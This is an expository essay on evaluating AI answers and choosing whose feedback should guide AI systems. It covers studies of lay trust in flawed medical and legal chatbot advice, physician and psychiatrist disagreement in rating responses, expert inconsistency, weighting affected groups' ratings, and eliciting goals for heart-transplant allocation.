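When an answer depends on medical or legal facts, users may not be able to tell whether it is good. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to patients' questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Four physicians graded 150 of the model's answers and rated 44% of them low in accuracy.

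The lay readers found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice. They identified the author correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Some low-accuracy answers may not have been plainly false, since an answer counted as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the other said "yes". But the readers gave developers almost no warning about the answers that worried physicians.

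In a more recent study with more encouraging results, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot answers on five common health problems. The table gives the share of people who agreed or disagreed that the advice was accurate.

| Advice | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate: chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
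| Inaccurate: rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Inaccurate: headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Inaccurate: heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Inaccurate: child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Average of the ten accurate answers | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Many individuals made mistakes, but for all 15 answers, more people gave the right verdict than the wrong one. A panel of this size would therefore have sorted every answer correctly, much as Condorcet's argument predicts. A small panel would have been far less reliable. A majority of three people picked at random from those with an opinion about the bad headache advice would reject it only about 56% of the time.

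The result may not extend to harder questions. Denecke and Gabarron chose health problems that they expected people to understand easily, and judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without asking a clinician. If most people shared the same wrong belief about an unfamiliar drug, a larger panel would be more likely to make the same mistake. People did poorly even on chest pain, a familiar problem where bad advice could be fatal.

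*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, people could tell the two apart more often than chance, but recognising who wrote an answer is a different skill from recognising whether it is right. A developer who trained a model on the willingness ratings would be rewarding advice that people would follow, whether or not it was legally sound.

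Patients and physicians can both be right about the same answer, since it may be clearer than a doctor's and still contain a dangerous error. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers. In one of the studies it covers, physicians judged a small number of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful. Whether an answer contains a dangerous error is a question of fact, so the patient, like Brennan's defendant, needs a competent judgement more than a say in it.

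### How often do physicians agree?

If developers turn to experts instead, they have to decide what to do when the experts disagree. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers that uses grading criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

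The physicians judged the criterion to be met 77% of the time. If each had done so at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. They agreed much more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

Differences between individual physicians explained only about 2% of the variation in verdicts, so removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would not have helped much. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when a question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, but in only 13% when nothing was uncertain or when medicine had no settled answer. This suggests that some disputes among experts would disappear if the patient told them more. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

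Some of the criteria called for more than medical knowledge. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify them, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning that they concerned what a good answer ought to be like. The models' classifications agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. Each criterion also carries between −10 and 10 points, and somebody had to decide how many points a missing warning or a clear explanation was worth.

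HealthBench's physicians disagreed especially often, in about 26% of cases, on criteria about emergency referrals. They may have disagreed about how likely an emergency was, which is a factual question. But they may also have disagreed about how many unnecessary trips to hospital are worth making to catch one emergency in time. Patients make those trips and suffer if nobody catches the emergency, so they have a strong claim to a say in that trade-off. The physicians could only guess how patients would make it.

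Nearly all the cases had just two graders, so a disagreement usually left no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians grading inconsistently. OpenAI also had a language model, GPT-4.1, apply the criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Using the model makes grading much cheaper, but it doesn't show whose view of a disputed answer is right.

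### When clinicians share a goal but not a method

OpenAI's work on distressed users is the clearest case of a company using expert feedback to change a model's behaviour. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models. They found fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o:

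| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesirable responses |
|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% |

We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the clinicians, because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4o and OpenAI also changed its definitions of good behaviour and its training. The same network of clinicians supplied the advice and the ratings, so a rater might favour answers that reflected her colleagues' approach. OpenAI reports larger reductions of 65% to 80% in real conversations, but these compare the model with an earlier version of GPT-5.

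The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How much better this is than chance depends on how many responses they rejected. If each clinician had rejected half the responses at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. If each had rejected a fifth at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance.

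*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement on a more detailed task. Three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 AI responses on eight qualities, using shared instructions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and near 0 if one rater's scores barely predict another's. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 commonly regarded as the minimum acceptable. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

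The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists and found that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another focused more on keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. All three presumably wanted the person to survive, so much of their disagreement was probably about means. For example, they might disagree about whether to tell someone to call a helpline immediately or to keep them talking first. Evidence about what happens to people after each kind of response could help settle this, but the researchers had written the prompts themselves, so there were no real patients to follow.

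Averaging the ratings would hide the dispute. If the psychiatrists gave a response 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, the average would be 3, the same as if they had all given it a 3. A model trained on such averages might learn a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would recommend. Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to preserve the disagreement. That is good advice for collecting data, but the model still has to respond to a person in crisis, and someone has to choose which approach it follows.

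People who have lived through such a crisis might help with that choice by saying which responses would have made them stop talking, although what worked for one person might be dangerous for another. Clinicians supplied the ratings in both studies, so neither study can show whether these people would prefer one of the three approaches.

### Experts who change their minds

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine people with backgrounds in language technology research or the IT industry, who had scored business proposals based on patents. When some of them scored proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. The 37.5% figure could come from as few as eight scores, so it is a rough guide at best. But if experts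 are this inconsistent, some of the apparent disagreement between two experts comes from each one's own inconsistency.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get a small language model from 2024 to reproduce each expert's scores. With one method, its average accuracy was about 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. The experts' explanations didn't help much. When the researchers added an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background, the model became less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or later given reasons that differed from the ones they had used. A stronger model might also have made better use of the explanations.

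The experts' disagreements were partly about facts, such as the size of a market, and partly about what counts as innovative. The study measured how well a model could copy the experts, not how well the experts predicted which businesses would succeed. A model that copied an expert perfectly could therefore still give an investor bad advice.

### Asking both groups about the same answers

Researchers need to ask experts and affected people about the same answers to find out whether the two groups disagree. Two recent studies did this, but the groups answered different questions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how clear, trustworthy and supportive medical answers were, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy, style and precision of language. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), participants used an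 AI system to prepare for a medical appointment and rated the experience. Three clinicians later rated the clinical quality of a sample of what the system wrote.

This division of labour follows Coyne's advice to ask people about what they are in a position to judge. But it can't show whether the groups conflict. If patients gave an answer 5 for tone and physicians gave it 2 for accuracy, they might still agree completely about both qualities. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question, such as which of two responses a patient should receive, and ask for their reasons. The appointment study also can't show how often its three clinicians would have agreed with each other, because each sampled exchange went to only one of them.

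Even when people answer the same question, their answers may reflect both their factual beliefs and their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car will steer perfectly may prefer the short road, and someone who doubts this may prefer the long one, even if both care equally about speed and safety. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about what an AI system could do.

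An engineer and a passenger might therefore rate the two roads differently even if neither has a conflict of interest. If the developers told both how often the car makes mistakes, the two might come to agree. If they still disagreed, the passenger might be less willing to risk her life to save ten minutes, and no expert could correct her about that.

### Giving more weight to the people affected

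Developers have also tried to give affected people more influence over feedback. In 2023, Eve Fleisig and colleagues built models to predict how the group targeted by a statement would rate it. This matters when the group is a small share of the annotators. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to the group, and 80% of them find a statement offensive, compared with 20% of the other annotators. Only 23% of annotators would object, so a majority vote would label the statement harmless. A model that correctly predicted the target group's ratings would show that 80% of the group found the statement offensive.

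The group's members know best whether a statement offends them, and they are also the people it is most likely to hurt. This case is easy because competence and stakes are both reasons to give the same people more influence. Deciding what to do with the prediction is harder. Whether most members find a statement offensive is a question of fact, but removing it from a website also affects the person who wrote it and other people who want to read it, and the group's ratings alone don't show how much each of them has at stake.

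An earlier project, WeBuildAI, went further in 2019 by letting participants set the voting weights of different stakeholder groups in an algorithm for distributing donated food. They chose unequal weights, a rare example of people openly choosing unequal formal power over an algorithm. But such weights don't show why people chose them. One participant might favour the organisations that receive the food because they depend on it, and another might favour the staff because they know which deliveries are practical.

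Wojtowicz and colleagues have since developed the mathematics further. They note recent calls to collect preferences from individuals or groups instead of pooling everyone's anonymously, and they tested their welfare formula on preferences about charitable food distribution, among other subjects. The weights are an input to the formula, so someone still has to justify them.

### Choosing goals for heart transplants

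Most feedback on AI concerns particular answers or decisions. In organ allocation, for example, researchers have often asked people which of two patients should receive an organ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) objects that this confuses means with ends. A person may want a fair system that saves as many years of life as possible but not know which choice of patient would achieve that.

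They therefore asked participants to compare the overall results of different systems. One system might give recipients more years of life but provide fewer transplants to people from poor areas. Each participant made about 40 comparisons, which the researchers used to estimate how much weight that person gave to each of six goals. They then averaged the weights, counting all 26 participants equally.

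| Goal | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Chance of a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Shorter journeys for donor hearts | 0.04 |

In ten further comparisons, the estimates correctly predicted a participant's answer 76% of the time on average. The researchers then trained a system to choose recipients to meet the weighted goals, and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. A score of 100% would match the best choices possible with advance knowledge of which patients and hearts would arrive. The system scored 95%, and current United States policy scored 66%.

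Most of this improvement didn't depend on the detailed weights. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life scored 92%, about nine tenths of the way from the current policy's score to the new system's. The survey mattered more for fairness. Under the simple rule, about 61% of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant, compared with 66% under the new system. The new system yielded only about a tenth of a year less life per donor than the simple rule.

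This is close to the division of labour that Landa and Pevnick doubted, in which citizens choose the goals and experts choose the means. It works better here than it would for most political questions, because the goals are measurable and a simulation can estimate how far each policy achieves them. Clinical experts still had an important influence on the goals, since they helped choose the six that participants could weigh. A participant who thought parents of young children should have priority could not express that view by comparing the options.

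The participants came from academic communities, and the researchers did not select them for having a personal stake in transplants. They differed in what they wanted, especially for biologically disadvantaged patients (those with blood type O or with antibodies that rule out many donors). The weight they gave to helping these patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. These were differences over values, and averaging the weights resolved them by giving everyone the same influence.

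People on the waiting list might have given very different answers. Suppose ten patients with blood type O had joined the 26 participants and cared only about transplants for people like themselves. The average weight of that goal would have risen from 0.10 to 0.35, and the weight of years of life gained would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding one such patient and counting her answers ten times would have had the same effect. She would have a strong claim to be heard because her life might depend on the policy, but so would a patient with blood type A who might lose a heart to her.
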